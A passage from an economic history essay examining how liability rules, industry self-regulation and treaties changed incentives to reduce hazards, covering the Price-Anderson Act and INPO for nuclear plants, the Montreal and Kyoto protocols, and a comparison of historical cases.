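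Congress responded in September 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. It required each plant owner to buy $60 million of liability insurance, promised up to $500 million more from the government, and capped the owner's liability at the combined $560 million. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, concluded in 2021 that the Act had removed a barrier to private companies, which had feared enormous claims after a catastrophe.

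In return, owners must accept all liability for nuclear damages that courts award to the public, and after a severe release they must waive most of their legal defences (Congressional Research Service, *Price-Anderson Act*, 2025). The Act therefore comes close to no-fault liability for the worst accidents, but only up to the cap.

The industry has since taken over most of the government's share. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay an equal amount per reactor, whichever plant was at fault. The maximum is about $158 million per reactor, or $165.9 million with a 5% surcharge, which brings the total, including the insurance, to about $16.3 billion. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so paying the full amount would take more than six years. Congress would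 decide whether to pay for any damage above the $16.3 billion total.

The sums were much smaller for most of the Act's history. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) gave the required cover as about $660 million. By the mid-2000s the total had reached about $10.7 billion, according to U.S. Senate Report 109-99.

No American accident has yet done enough damage to the public to require these contributions. The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, when insurers had $140 million available. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who left the area, and some families returned what they had not spent. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003,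 insurers had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

### The subsidy and the incentive to take care

Supporters of the Act value this quick and certain compensation. Critics call the cap a subsidy, because it spares owners the cost of insuring against the most severe accidents. They can point to the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, where three reactors released radiation and media reports put the damage to the public at more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion.

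The value of the subsidy depends mainly on the probability of an accident whose damage exceeds the liability cap. Suppose an accident at an American reactor did $90 billion of damage, about $73.7 billion of it above the cap. If the probability were one in 100,000 a year, the expected cost of the uncovered part would be about $740,000 per reactor per year. If it were one in 10,000, the expected cost would be about $7.4 million. For comparison, the average premium for the first $500 million of cover at a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025. Large releases have been too rare for anyone to choose confidently between these probabilities, so any single precise figure for the subsidy is doubtful.

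The same example shows how little of the damage the owner at fault would pay for:

| Who would pay | Amount |
|---|---|
| Insurers of the site | $0.5 billion |
| Owner of the reactor at fault | $0.17 billion |
| Owners of the other 94 reactors | $15.6 billion |
| Nobody, unless Congress voted the money | $73.7 billion |

A precaution that reduced the damage from $90 billion to $30 billion would save the public $60 billion but would not reduce the owner's contribution. Below the cap, the owner gains only a little from reducing the damage. An accident that did $10 billion of damage would cost every owner, including the one at fault, $100 million per reactor. The owner at fault would also lose the reactor, but that loss would be about as large in a moderate accident as in a catastrophe.

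*Nuclear Power* (2026), from the free-market research institute AIER, argues that the cap on liability also left the NRC to set safety standards that insurers would otherwise have set, and that federal rules led to costly overdesign. American boiler insurers set standards successfully, but they could learn from frequent explosions among a very large number of boilers. Reactor insurers have fewer than a hundred reactors and almost no large claims to learn from. Even without a cap, they would have to guess the probability of a catastrophe, and an owner that could not pay for the damage would have little reason to buy full cover.

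Sharing the cost gives owners a reason to care about safety at one another's plants. An owner may have to pay up to $165.9 million per reactor for an accident at a plant it does not run. But an owner that makes its reactor safer receives only about 1/95 of the saving to the pool, much as the first railway to buy automatic couplers received little of their benefit. The owners as a group would gain from a way to make every member take more care.

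### What the industry did after Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did little harm to public health, but it hurt the whole industry. Claims Journal (2010) reported that it halted nuclear development, which affected companies with no connection to the plant. Later in 1979, utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and raise standards, as a panel set up by President Carter had recommended.

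According to NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the industry was motivated by the recognition that any one utility's actions affect all the others. The utilities oversaw INPO but also gave it enough authority to press individual members to change. An obvious weakness is that INPO depends on money from the companies it criticises. INPO executive Jeff Place told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, that the chief executives on INPO's board expect it to be demanding.

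At the time of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspected each plant about every two years. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* counted 104 reactors at 66 sites under 26 utilities at that time. An inspection team has about 20 members, and INPO grades each plant from 1 (the best) to 4. Bradshaw (2021), a union representative, described a two-week visit in which evaluators followed jobs across the site and identified five strengths and two areas for improvement.

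INPO reports these grades at a conference of utility chief executives, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. They must attend, and those with poorly graded plants have to explain to their peers what went wrong and how they will fix it. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant but knew less about two of its coal-fired units. A problem that might otherwise have stayed with a plant manager therefore reached someone who could pay for the repair.

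INPO's grades may also affect what a plant pays for insurance. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring owners to insure against the cost of stabilising and cleaning up their own sites. The minimum cover is now $1.06 billion, and only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, sells it. The insurer belongs to its policyholders, so careful owners would want it to charge careless ones more. But the evidence that it uses INPO's grades to do so is weak. It includes a 2012 claim by an anonymous contributor to NukeWorker, an online forum for plant staff, that a good grade kept the insurance rate lower.

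The best-known study of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, supports the view that pressure from other companies mattered. Drawing on well over a hundred interviews, Rees found appalling safety practices before 1979 and a remarkable change afterwards, in which INPO was a powerful force. The title refers to the utilities, each of which depended on the conduct of the rest. Rees called the result communitarian regulation, meaning that the companies governed themselves as a community with shared standards.

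### Why safer plants also earned more

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island. By 2010, the industry's capacity factor had been above 90% for three years. Capacity factor is the electricity that plants produce as a share of what they could produce at constant full power. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports a capacity factor of 92% for 2024.

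A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to fuel, so an owner saves little by leaving it idle. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour. The owner would lose about $29 million in sales from a month's shutdown, and would gain about $112 million a year by raising the capacity factor from 60% to 92%. A year's shutdown would cost about $320 million, nearly twice the maximum the owner would have to contribute for that reactor after an accident.

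Many measures that keep a reactor running also make an accident less likely. A failed pump, a stuck valve or an operator's mistake can force a shutdown, and can start an accident if other equipment also fails. An owner who prevents such failures to sell more electricity therefore makes the plant somewhat safer too. Place told Gallier that the goal of INPO's strategy is to halve the number of events that could lead to more serious ones, and that the industry has beaten its target every year.

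Utility officials credit INPO with much of the improvement in capacity factors. A change in how companies earned money from reactors also contributed. From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that competed in wholesale electricity markets. Some policymakers feared that profit-seeking owners would neglect safety, while others expected them to manage the plants better.

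Hausman (2014) tested these predictions in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* by comparing changes in safety at the plants that were sold with changes over the same period at those that were not. On several measures, safety improved after the sales and the end of price regulation, and the sold plants also generated more electricity. In a shorter article, *Despite previous worries*, she wrote more cautiously that safety had not worsened and might have improved. She explained that managers in a competitive market have an interest in avoiding safety incidents. An independent company loses the market price of every unit of electricity it fails to produce, whereas a regulated utility could often pass the costs of poor management on to its customers.

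The result is good evidence that profit did not make everyday operation more dangerous. But Hausman could measure only events frequent enough to count, and none of the plants had a catastrophe. Wolak and Taylor also credit INPO with close monitoring and strong incentives, but warn that restructuring the electricity industry created new conflicts between public safety and companies' finances.

### Davis-Besse and Fukushima

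The link between safety and reliable operation is weakest when an owner has to stop the reactor to look for a problem. In early 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining held in the high-pressure water. The damage had been growing for years while the plant sold electricity, and neither INPO's visiting teams nor the NRC's inspectors had found it. The NRC had let the plant run some weeks past the date by which it wanted vulnerable reactors inspected.

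The company earned money each week it put off a proper inspection. The plant looked reliable until someone found the hole, so a high capacity factor was not proof of safety.

An owner also gains little extra output from protection against very rare events, such as a higher sea wall, and much of the benefit would go to neighbours who avoid damage. In 2011, an earthquake and tsunami overwhelmed the Fukushima plant, where known problems had gone uncorrected for years. In Nilsen (2026), *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the NRC, blames years of collusion between the government and the operator. Independent inspectors had found safety problems, but the regulators in effect let the plant police itself, and its own inspections missed some of them. Japanese courts later blamed the collusion too.

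The Japanese operators also shared a reputation, so an accident at one company's plant threatened them all. That common interest was not enough to make Fukushima's owner protect the plant against the tsunami.

### Whether self-regulation needs a public regulator

INPO has always worked alongside the NRC, which also held utilities to stricter standards after Three Mile Island (Energy Innovation Reform Project, 2026). Companies complained that detailed rules distracted them from more important problems, and in 2000 the NRC introduced a system that focused on measured performance. Because both kinds of oversight became stricter at the same time, the improvement after 1979 does not show what INPO could have achieved without the NRC.

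The NRC can also order a plant to shut down, which gives a chief executive another reason to fix problems that INPO finds. The two bodies also cooperate on training. INPO's accreditation programme meets an NRC requirement, and the NRC checks the process each year. Three of the five people on each accrediting panel come from outside the utilities.

An industry body has some advantages over a government agency. INPO has about 300 staff and another 60 on loan from the industry, and Place says it examines matters the NRC usually does not, such as how a company's head office performs. Companies may also admit mistakes more readily to peers in private, but outsiders cannot then check whether INPO has gone easy on a member.

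Public oversight also had gaps. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the watchdog group POGO counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 plants had yet to complete, although the NRC had classed some of the underlying problems as resolved as early as 1978. One of these problems, which could have led to a meltdown, had reappeared four times in the eleven years since the NRC declared it resolved. The plants had not finished this work despite having a known fix, a regulator and INPO's inspections.

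After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the presidential commission suggested that oil companies create a body like INPO. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said this should be in addition to strong federal regulation. *Safety is not proprietary*, a chapter of the commission's report, argues that government oversight alone could not reduce the risks as far as possible, and that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depends on its worst performers. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* adds that nuclear companies, like oil companies, rely on government permission to operate. A company would have less to fear from another's accident if the government would never withdraw that permission.

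The United States is reducing government inspection of nuclear plants while INPO continues its work. In March 2026 the NRC adopted changes that, with earlier savings and a proposal on security, cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Each plant will keep its two on-site inspectors. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing its reform push, NRC approves significant revisions to reactor oversight process* (2026) puts the reduction in resources for security inspections at about 50%.

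The NRC argues that plants perform better than in 2000 and that many inspections now find very little. This could mean that owners no longer need as much checking, or that they take care because they expect inspectors to come. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed. The employee did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident, given the industry's own focus on safety, but said they could lead inspectors to miss some problems.

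If public inspection contributes much to everyday safety, the cuts in inspection should make minor failures more frequent within a few years. The effect on the risk of a meltdown would be much harder to detect. In a September letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had properly evaluated the combined effect of its reforms, which include the inspection cuts and changes to 47 regulations.

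## Ozone-depleting gases and carbon dioxide

The American nuclear regulator can order a plant to shut down, but no authority can order a country to stop polluting the atmosphere. A global hazard like this shrinks only when enough governments expect to gain from reducing it. In Montreal in 1987, governments agreed to cut production of ozone-destroying gases. Every country has since joined the treaty, and emissions of these gases have fallen by more than 95%. Ten years later, in Kyoto, governments agreed to limit carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases. The United States never ratified that treaty, China and India had no obligations under it, and worldwide emissions kept rising. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) attributes much of the difference to what the United States expected to gain and lose from each treaty.

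### How chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and cataracts. General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1920s as a safe gas for refrigerators, since they were nonflammable and nontoxic. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, insulating foam, air conditioning and the cleaning of electronic parts. CFCs are very stable, and in the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released, about a billion pounds, were still in the atmosphere (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*).

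In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. It then gives up that atom and can react with another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom can destroy a great many. Some CFCs last a century or more, so the damage continues long after emissions stop.

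American consumers responded by cutting their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the EPA banned CFCs in most sprays. The ban cost little because pump sprays and other propellants could replace them. Other uses of CFCs continued to grow, and the theory remained in dispute until 1985, when British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. Two years later, research aircraft over Antarctica detected chlorine monoxide, the compound that forms when chlorine takes oxygen from ozone.

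### Substitutes and producers in the mid-1980s

By the late 1970s DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had identified several replacements, but all were too toxic or too expensive. According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont identified the most important one, chlorine-free HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. It then stopped funding research on replacements because customers would not pay more while CFCs remained on sale.

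DuPont expected the substitutes to cost five to ten times as much as the common CFCs, but the gas is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a tenfold price rise would add $18.

The industry was also concentrated in a few companies. Maxwell and Briscoe count fewer than half a dozen major producers, and according to Smith (1998), DuPont alone had half of the American market and 27% of the world market in 1985. Governments could therefore control most of the supply by regulating a few companies, all of which had chemists who could develop substitutes.

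### Why the United States gained from acting alone

Before the treaty took effect, the EPA estimated that complying with it would cost the United States $21 billion in 1985 dollars. It put the benefits to Americans at $3,575 billion if every party complied, and at $1,373 billion if the United States made the cuts alone. Most of the estimated benefit was the value of better health. The EPA projected that, without controls, more than five million Americans would die of skin cancer by 2165.

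American cuts alone would mainly have delayed ozone loss. In the projections Sunstein cites, the ozone layer would lose 15.7% by 2050 without controls and 10.4% if only the United States acted. By 2100 the losses would be nearly the same, 50% and 49%, because other countries' emissions would have grown. With the treaty, the loss in 2100 would be 1.2%. Several decades of delay were worth far more than $21 billion to the United States, but lasting protection required other countries to act too.

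Sunstein concludes that the American government pressed for deep cuts because they served the country's interests. The Reagan administration had been divided, with the budget office sceptical and the EPA in favour. A study by the president's economic advisers helped settle the dispute by finding that the benefits far exceeded the costs, using either the industry's cost estimate or the EPA's.

### Free-riding, trade restrictions and the fund

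Other governments had less to gain. Britain exported CFCs, and the British producer Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) strongly influenced the government's position. The European Community wanted only a freeze on production, while the Americans proposed a 95% cut. The treaty set a 50% cut by 1998. Poorer countries used small amounts of the gases but expected to need more refrigeration, and skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin.

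Even a country that would benefit from a treaty may prefer to let others cut their emissions. Suppose ten countries can each make a cut that costs them 4 and gives all ten countries a benefit of 1 each. A country that cuts alone loses 3. If all ten cut, each receives 10 and pays 4, so it gains 6. But a country that leaves the cutting to the other nine receives 9 and pays nothing. This is called free-riding, and if every government reasons the same way, nobody cuts.

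Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* argues that a treaty has to change such incentives so that countries benefit from cooperating. The Montreal Protocol did this partly by banning members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. Members also threatened to extend the ban to goods made using CFCs. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes the result as a tipping point, with each new member shrinking the market open to outsiders until staying out became too costly.

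In the same ten-country example, joining costs a country 3 after subtracting the benefit it gets from its own cut. Suppose an outsider loses 0.5 in trade for each country that has joined. When three have joined, staying out costs 1.5, so the others stay out. When seven have joined, staying out costs 3.5, so the remaining three join. The threat only works if outsiders believe it, and they may not, because members also lose trade when they carry it out.

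The treaty gave poorer countries more time and money. They could increase their use of CFCs up to a limit for ten years before they had to make cuts. At a 1990 meeting in London, richer countries agreed to set up a fund, initially worth about $400 million, to help poorer countries pay for the change. Sunstein regards these payments as necessary because poorer governments did not think the cuts were worthwhile without them. Because every country eventually joined, nobody can compare members with a similar group that faced no trade restrictions or received no money, so the separate effect of each term remains uncertain.

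### DuPont's part in the treaty

Like the makers of leaded petrol, the CFC producers spent years disputing the science. DuPont promised in the mid-1970s to stop making the gases if credible evidence showed a threat to health, but meanwhile led the opposition to further controls. In 1986 it began to support international limits. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, credits DuPont with breaking the producers' united opposition.

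DuPont still resisted deep cuts after the treaty. The critical case study *Du Pont* quotes a letter of 4 March 1988 in which the company's chairman, Richard Heckert, told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions. Later that month, a scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont decided to end production altogether.

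DuPont said it had followed the science, and one official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. Maxwell and Briscoe believe the company made the commercial decision in 1986. The 1978 ban on sprays had left American producers with too many factories and thin margins. The substitutes were harder to make, so fewer companies could compete and prices would be higher. But customers would buy them only if governments restricted the cheaper CFCs, so DuPont had a reason to want a treaty.

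There is evidence against another common explanation, that DuPont wanted a ban because its CFC patents were expiring. Smith dates their expiry to the 1940s, and DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had not influenced the decision. CFCs also made up only 2% of the company's sales, so it had little to lose by giving them up.

DuPont does not seem to have had a finished substitute ready. Smith found that it spent nothing on developing substitutes in the early 1980s and raised this research to the company's normal level only after the treaty. Falkner reports that it spent more than $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989. Some of the expected market never appeared, because electronics firms switched to cleaning with water or redesigned their processes to need no cleaning. Congress also taxed windfall profits on CFCs and limited HCFCs, early substitutes that did less damage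 to ozone but still contained chlorine. Multinational Monitor (1990) compared DuPont's renaming of its substitutes to the choice of the name "Ethyl", which did not mention lead.

On this evidence, DuPont accepted limits only when science and the threat of regulation left it little choice. It then moved ahead of the other producers because it expected to profit from the change.

### How the treaty made CFCs easier to replace

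Sunstein thought American companies had already made significant progress on substitutes by 1986, which would mean the fix came before the treaty. Dugoua (2023) tested this in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 leading substitutes. She compared them with those on other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection with ozone.

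Few patents or articles on the substitutes appeared before 1987. Relative to the comparison group, patents then rose by about 400% and articles by about 500%. A second statistical method gave smaller increases of 135% and 180%. The number of patents rose gradually after the Montreal Protocol was signed, which suggests that companies had not been hiding finished inventions, since they would probably have filed those patents right away. Chemists had known about the molecules in theory for decades, but they still had to learn how toxic they were, how they behaved under pressure and how to adapt machines to them.

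The treaty may not have caused the whole increase. Proof that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole came within months of the signing, and it would have led companies to expect stricter national laws even without the treaty. But public pressure on brands is an unlikely explanation, because Dugoua found a similar rise for substitutes that consumers never encountered.

She describes a repeated process in which a modest but binding limit pushed companies into research, the research lowered the expected cost of further cuts, and governments could then agree to a stricter limit. In London in 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. Falkner emphasises that companies also influenced the rules, because governments depended on them to judge what was technically possible. The original treaty left out HCFCs, which producers planned to sell as replacements.

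The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the projections of the 2022 scientific assessment. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have declined by about a third since around 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. The hole's size is a less reliable measure of recovery. It was small in 2025, but Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) reports that unusually warm conditions in the polar stratosphere probably helped. According to a timetable published by NOAA, the American atmospheric agency, the next full assessment is due at the end of 2026.

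### Why the Kyoto Protocol looked like a bad bargain

The Kyoto Protocol required industrial countries to bring their combined emissions about 5% below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. The American target was a 7% cut. Sunstein compared the EPA's ozone estimates with figures for Kyoto from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. These are the expected payoffs to the United States in billions of dollars, in 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto:

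| Treaty and who complies | Cost | Benefit | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, United States alone | 21 | 1,373 | 1,352 |
| Montreal, all parties | 21 | 3,575 | 3,554 |
| Kyoto, United States alone | 325 | 0 | −325 |
| Kyoto, all parties | 325 | 12 | −313 |

The zero is a rough assumption that American cuts alone would not have significantly reduced climate damage in the United States. On these figures, the country would have had a net loss even if every other country had complied, so it had a reason to stay out besides fear of free-riding.

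The cost was high because carbon dioxide comes from burning the fuels that power most of the economy. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer replying to Sunstein, stressed that far more activities contribute to climate change than to ozone loss, and that dealing with climate change requires a much wider range of measures. No small group of companies could replace coal and oil as the chemical companies replaced CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe also point out that each CFC user paid a small share of the cost of the ban, whereas the cost of limiting carbon dioxide falls heavily on particular industries.

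The benefit was small because Kyoto would have reduced warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, according to Nordhaus and Boyer. Past emissions would continue to warm the planet, the required cuts were modest, and the treaty exempted developing countries, where emissions were growing fastest. Nordhaus and Boyer also expected the United States to suffer less from warming than most other countries.

Several governments that supported Kyoto had agreed to little they had not already done. Russia's target was its 1990 level, but its emissions had already fallen to 70% of that level as its economy shrank, and it could sell the unused allowance. Germany accepted an 8% cut when its emissions had already fallen 10% after East German industry collapsed. Other countries were far from meeting their targets. By 2003, five years before the compliance period began, Canada's emissions were 24% above the 1990 level,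 while its target was 6% below it.

Kyoto also had no trade restrictions to discourage free-riding. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) warns that restrictions strong enough to work might not be credible in a climate treaty. Almost every manufactured product takes energy to make, so a ban on goods made with fossil fuels would stop much of world trade, at great cost to the countries imposing it. He recommends separate but linked agreements for individual gases.

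One such agreement is a later amendment to the Montreal Protocol that limits HFCs. These gases replaced many CFCs and do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. WMO (2025) reports that 164 parties have ratified the amendment and that it should avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century. CFCs also trap heat, and Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, credits the Montreal Protocol with doing more to limit greenhouse gases than the Kyoto Protocol had done.

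### Whether the estimates can support the comparison

Both sets of figures were open to political influence. The EPA wanted controls on CFCs, and its estimate included deaths as late as 2165 and used a low discount rate, which gives distant benefits more weight. A later calculation, based on a Canadian study, estimated that only 333,500 skin cancer deaths would be avoided worldwide by 2060. The periods are too different for a direct comparison, but much of the EPA's total clearly depended on people not yet born.

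Even if the EPA had overstated the benefits by a factor of 65, the United States would still have broken even by acting alone. The cost was also lower than expected. EPA's *Benefits of the CFC Phaseout* reports that companies often saved money when they stopped cleaning electronics with CFCs.

The Kyoto estimates varied much more. In an early analysis, the Clinton administration estimated that the agreement would add $70 to $110 a year to a family's energy bill, while an industry-funded study forecast a cost of $2,700 per household. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated a total American cost of $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits. Even at the lowest of these costs, the United States would have broken even only if its benefits were nearly eight times what Nordhaus and Boyer estimated.

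The result was much closer for the world as a whole. Nordhaus and Boyer's figures imply benefits of $96 billion and costs of $217 billion to $338 billion, so benefits two to four times as large would have exceeded the costs. Estimates of the total damage from climate change differed by more than that. Sunstein's figures are therefore good evidence of why American politicians thought Kyoto a bad bargain for their country, but weak evidence that it was a bad bargain for the world. He makes only the first claim, and believes a better treaty would be in the world's interest.

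The figures also don't prove that cost-benefit analysis decided American policy. In 1987 the Senate voted 80–2 for aggressive action on ozone before the president's advisers had settled their disagreement. Maxwell and Briscoe give much of the credit to public alarm about the ozone hole. Senators may have had a rough sense that the ozone treaty was cheap and the climate treaty expensive, as Sunstein suggests, without relying on anyone's calculations.

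### Cheaper solar power and batteries

Solar panels and batteries have become far cheaper since Sunstein wrote. In the ten-country example, each country lost by acting alone because a cut in emissions cost it 4 and brought it only 1 in benefits. If the cost fell below 1, every country would gain by cutting emissions, whatever the others did. Where solar power with batteries costs less than coal power, a government can save money by switching even if it places no value on the climate. That part of the climate problem has become more like the ozone problem the United States faced in 1987.

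Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argued that cheaper ways of cutting emissions would do little to change how unevenly countries benefit. This unevenness matters less for cuts that pay for themselves, but it still matters for those that remain expensive, such as cuts in cement production and long-distance flights, where cheap solar power is not enough.

Policy contributed to the fall in prices, but its share is hard to measure. Governments subsidised solar power while it still cost more than coal power, which encouraged manufacturers to expand and improve production. Much of the early progress in batteries came from their use in phones and laptops, which had nothing to do with climate policy. Dugoua cites studies of how inventors respond to prices. In one, a 10% rise in energy prices eventually led to about 3.5% more patents. In another, a 10% rise in petrol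 prices led to 8% to 10% more patents for clean cars. A carbon tax or a binding limit that makes fossil fuels more expensive should therefore encourage some of the inventions that make later emissions cuts cheaper.

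## What the historical cases share and where they differ

A carbon tax that leads engineers to invent a cheaper fix provides both the financial incentive and the workable fix, so the two conditions are harder to separate in history than in theory. The most useful cases for testing the claim are those where only one condition held. The second to fifth columns of this table describe each hazard before the incentives changed.

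| Hazard | Known fix | Who could apply it cheaply | Who paid for the harm | How soon results showed | What changed the incentives | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory machines | Simple guards | Employers | Mostly workers and their families | Soon, in large firms | Workers' compensation, 1911–21 | Injuries fell a long way, partly for other reasons |
| Roof falls in coal mines | Props | The miner in each room | Mostly miners and their families | Soon | Workers' compensation, but for the employer | Mining deaths appear to have risen |
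| Steamboat boilers | Better pumps, gauges and tests | Boat owners | Passengers and crew; owners lost the boat | Soon | Inspection law of 1852 | Death rate fell by about two-thirds |
| Factory boilers | Regular inspection | Insurers' inspectors | Workers; owners lost property | Defects at once, explosion rates over years | Insurance with inspection, from 1866 | Probably safer, but explosions remained common |
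| Railway couplers | Automatic couplers | Railways acting together | Mostly trainmen | Within about two years of the deadline | Federal law of 1893 | Coupling death rate fell by 55% |
| Leaded petrol | Alcohol, benzene, better refining | Refiners | The public | After decades | Catalytic converters and limits on lead | Ended in 1996 in the United States |
| Nuclear plants | For everyday failures | Plant owners | Owners up to a cap | Soon for everyday failures, almost never for meltdowns | Shared reputation and lost sales | More reliable plants; effect on meltdown risk unknown |
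| CFCs | Untested substitutes | A few chemical companies | The public worldwide | After decades | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Emissions fell by more than 95% |
| Carbon dioxide | Only at high cost in 1997 | No small group | The public worldwide | After decades | Kyoto changed little | Emissions kept rising |

### Whether each condition is necessary

In every case in the table where the hazard shrank, engineers had a fix or could develop one from something that partly worked. Chemical companies, for example, did most of their work on CFC substitutes after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol.

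It is harder to show that an incentive to reduce the hazard is necessary, because some hazards shrink as a by-product of other changes. Electric motors replaced the belts and shafts that had injured factory workers, and Aldrich credits the move from underground to strip mining with making coal mining safer. A company could have made either change to save money on production, even if it gained nothing from fewer injuries.

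Public money can also fund the search for a fix. In 1910 Congress set up the Bureau of Mines as a scientific body with no power to regulate. Aldrich reports that mine explosions then declined because of technologies the Bureau developed. Many coal companies were small and saw little payoff from a lower accident rate, so they would probably not have paid for the research themselves. But they had some reason to use the results, since an explosion could wreck a mine. Even so, six explosions in 1940 killed 276 men, and federal inspection of mines began the following year.

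If a fine counts as a financial incentive, almost any successful law requiring a precaution fits the claim, which makes the claim less informative. It still implies that a law will fail if people can ignore it at no cost. The steamboat law of 1838, with its perfunctory inspections, had no measurable effect, and the railways ignored Iowa's coupler law.

### Whether the two together are sufficient

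Two apparent counterexamples fit the pattern when the conditions are applied to the right party. Mine owners had a financial reason to prevent roof falls but no cheap way to do it. The railways as a group would have gained from automatic couplers, but each could save money by waiting for the others to adopt them.

Factory boilers are a more serious counterexample. Owners stood to lose their factories and could buy inspection, yet HSB says that most people dismissed explosions as acts of God. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, from March 1881, reports that 170 American boilers exploded in 1880, killing 259 people and injuring 555, by the Hartford company's count. The company had by then been selling inspection with insurance for about 14 years. Some owners may have judged correctly that the policy was not worth its price to them. But if others thought explosions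 unavoidable, they had a workable fix and a financial reason to use it, but didn't use it. A fix and an incentive are therefore sufficient only if the party who can act also recognises what it stands to gain.

### More exact conditions

The coal mines show that the cost of accidents should fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent them at the lowest cost. In a separate study of large employers and safety laws, Fishback found that big coal companies limited the scope of mining regulation and pressed for rules that inspectors enforced more against miners than against employers. This suited the companies, but for roof falls it also put the duty on the miners, who could prevent them at the lowest cost.

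That party must also bear enough of the harm. Let *s* be the share of the harm *h* that it pays for, so that its damages are *D = sh*. The decision rule then becomes

*s > c / [(p₀ − p₁)h]*.

A precaution saves an employer money if the employer's share of the harm is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the harm it prevents. If a machine guard costs $10 a year and prevents $100 of expected harm, an employer who pays for more than 10% of the harm will buy it. A redesign that costs $60 a year and prevents the same harm requires a share above 60%. Workers' compensation covered perhaps an eighth to a quarter of a dead worker's lost wages, which would have been enough to make the guard worth buying but not the redesign.

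A company that would pay for only a small share of the harm therefore still has a financial reason to make a cheap fix, but it may not have one to take an expensive precaution. In the example of a $90 billion nuclear accident, the owner at fault and its insurers would pay for less than 1% of the harm, so liability alone would justify only precautions that cost less than 1% of the harm they prevent. Nuclear operators improved anyway, because idle reactors lost them money.

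The party that pays must also be able to see whether its precautions work. Small workshops had too few deaths for an insurer to learn much from their records, and nobody could connect a particular illness with leaded petrol. Most states also wrote their workers' compensation laws for accidents first and extended them to disease later, starting with California in 1915, as Fishback explains in an encyclopedia article on workers' compensation. By 1939, 23 states covered at least some occupational diseases, and all did by the 1980s. For years, employers in many states could therefore owe compensation for an accident but nothing under the same law for a disease that developed slowly.

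If a new law is needed to create the incentive, a coalition that expects to gain has to support it. Employers, workers and insurers all expected to benefit from workers' compensation. The largest American meatpackers first opposed federal inspection but came to support the Meat Inspection Act of 1906 after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* damaged public trust in their products. They wanted taxpayers to pay for the inspectors, and the law placed a heavier burden on their smaller competitors. Such a coalition can get a law passed, but its members may care more about their own costs than about how much harm the law prevents.

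### Famous successes as a sample

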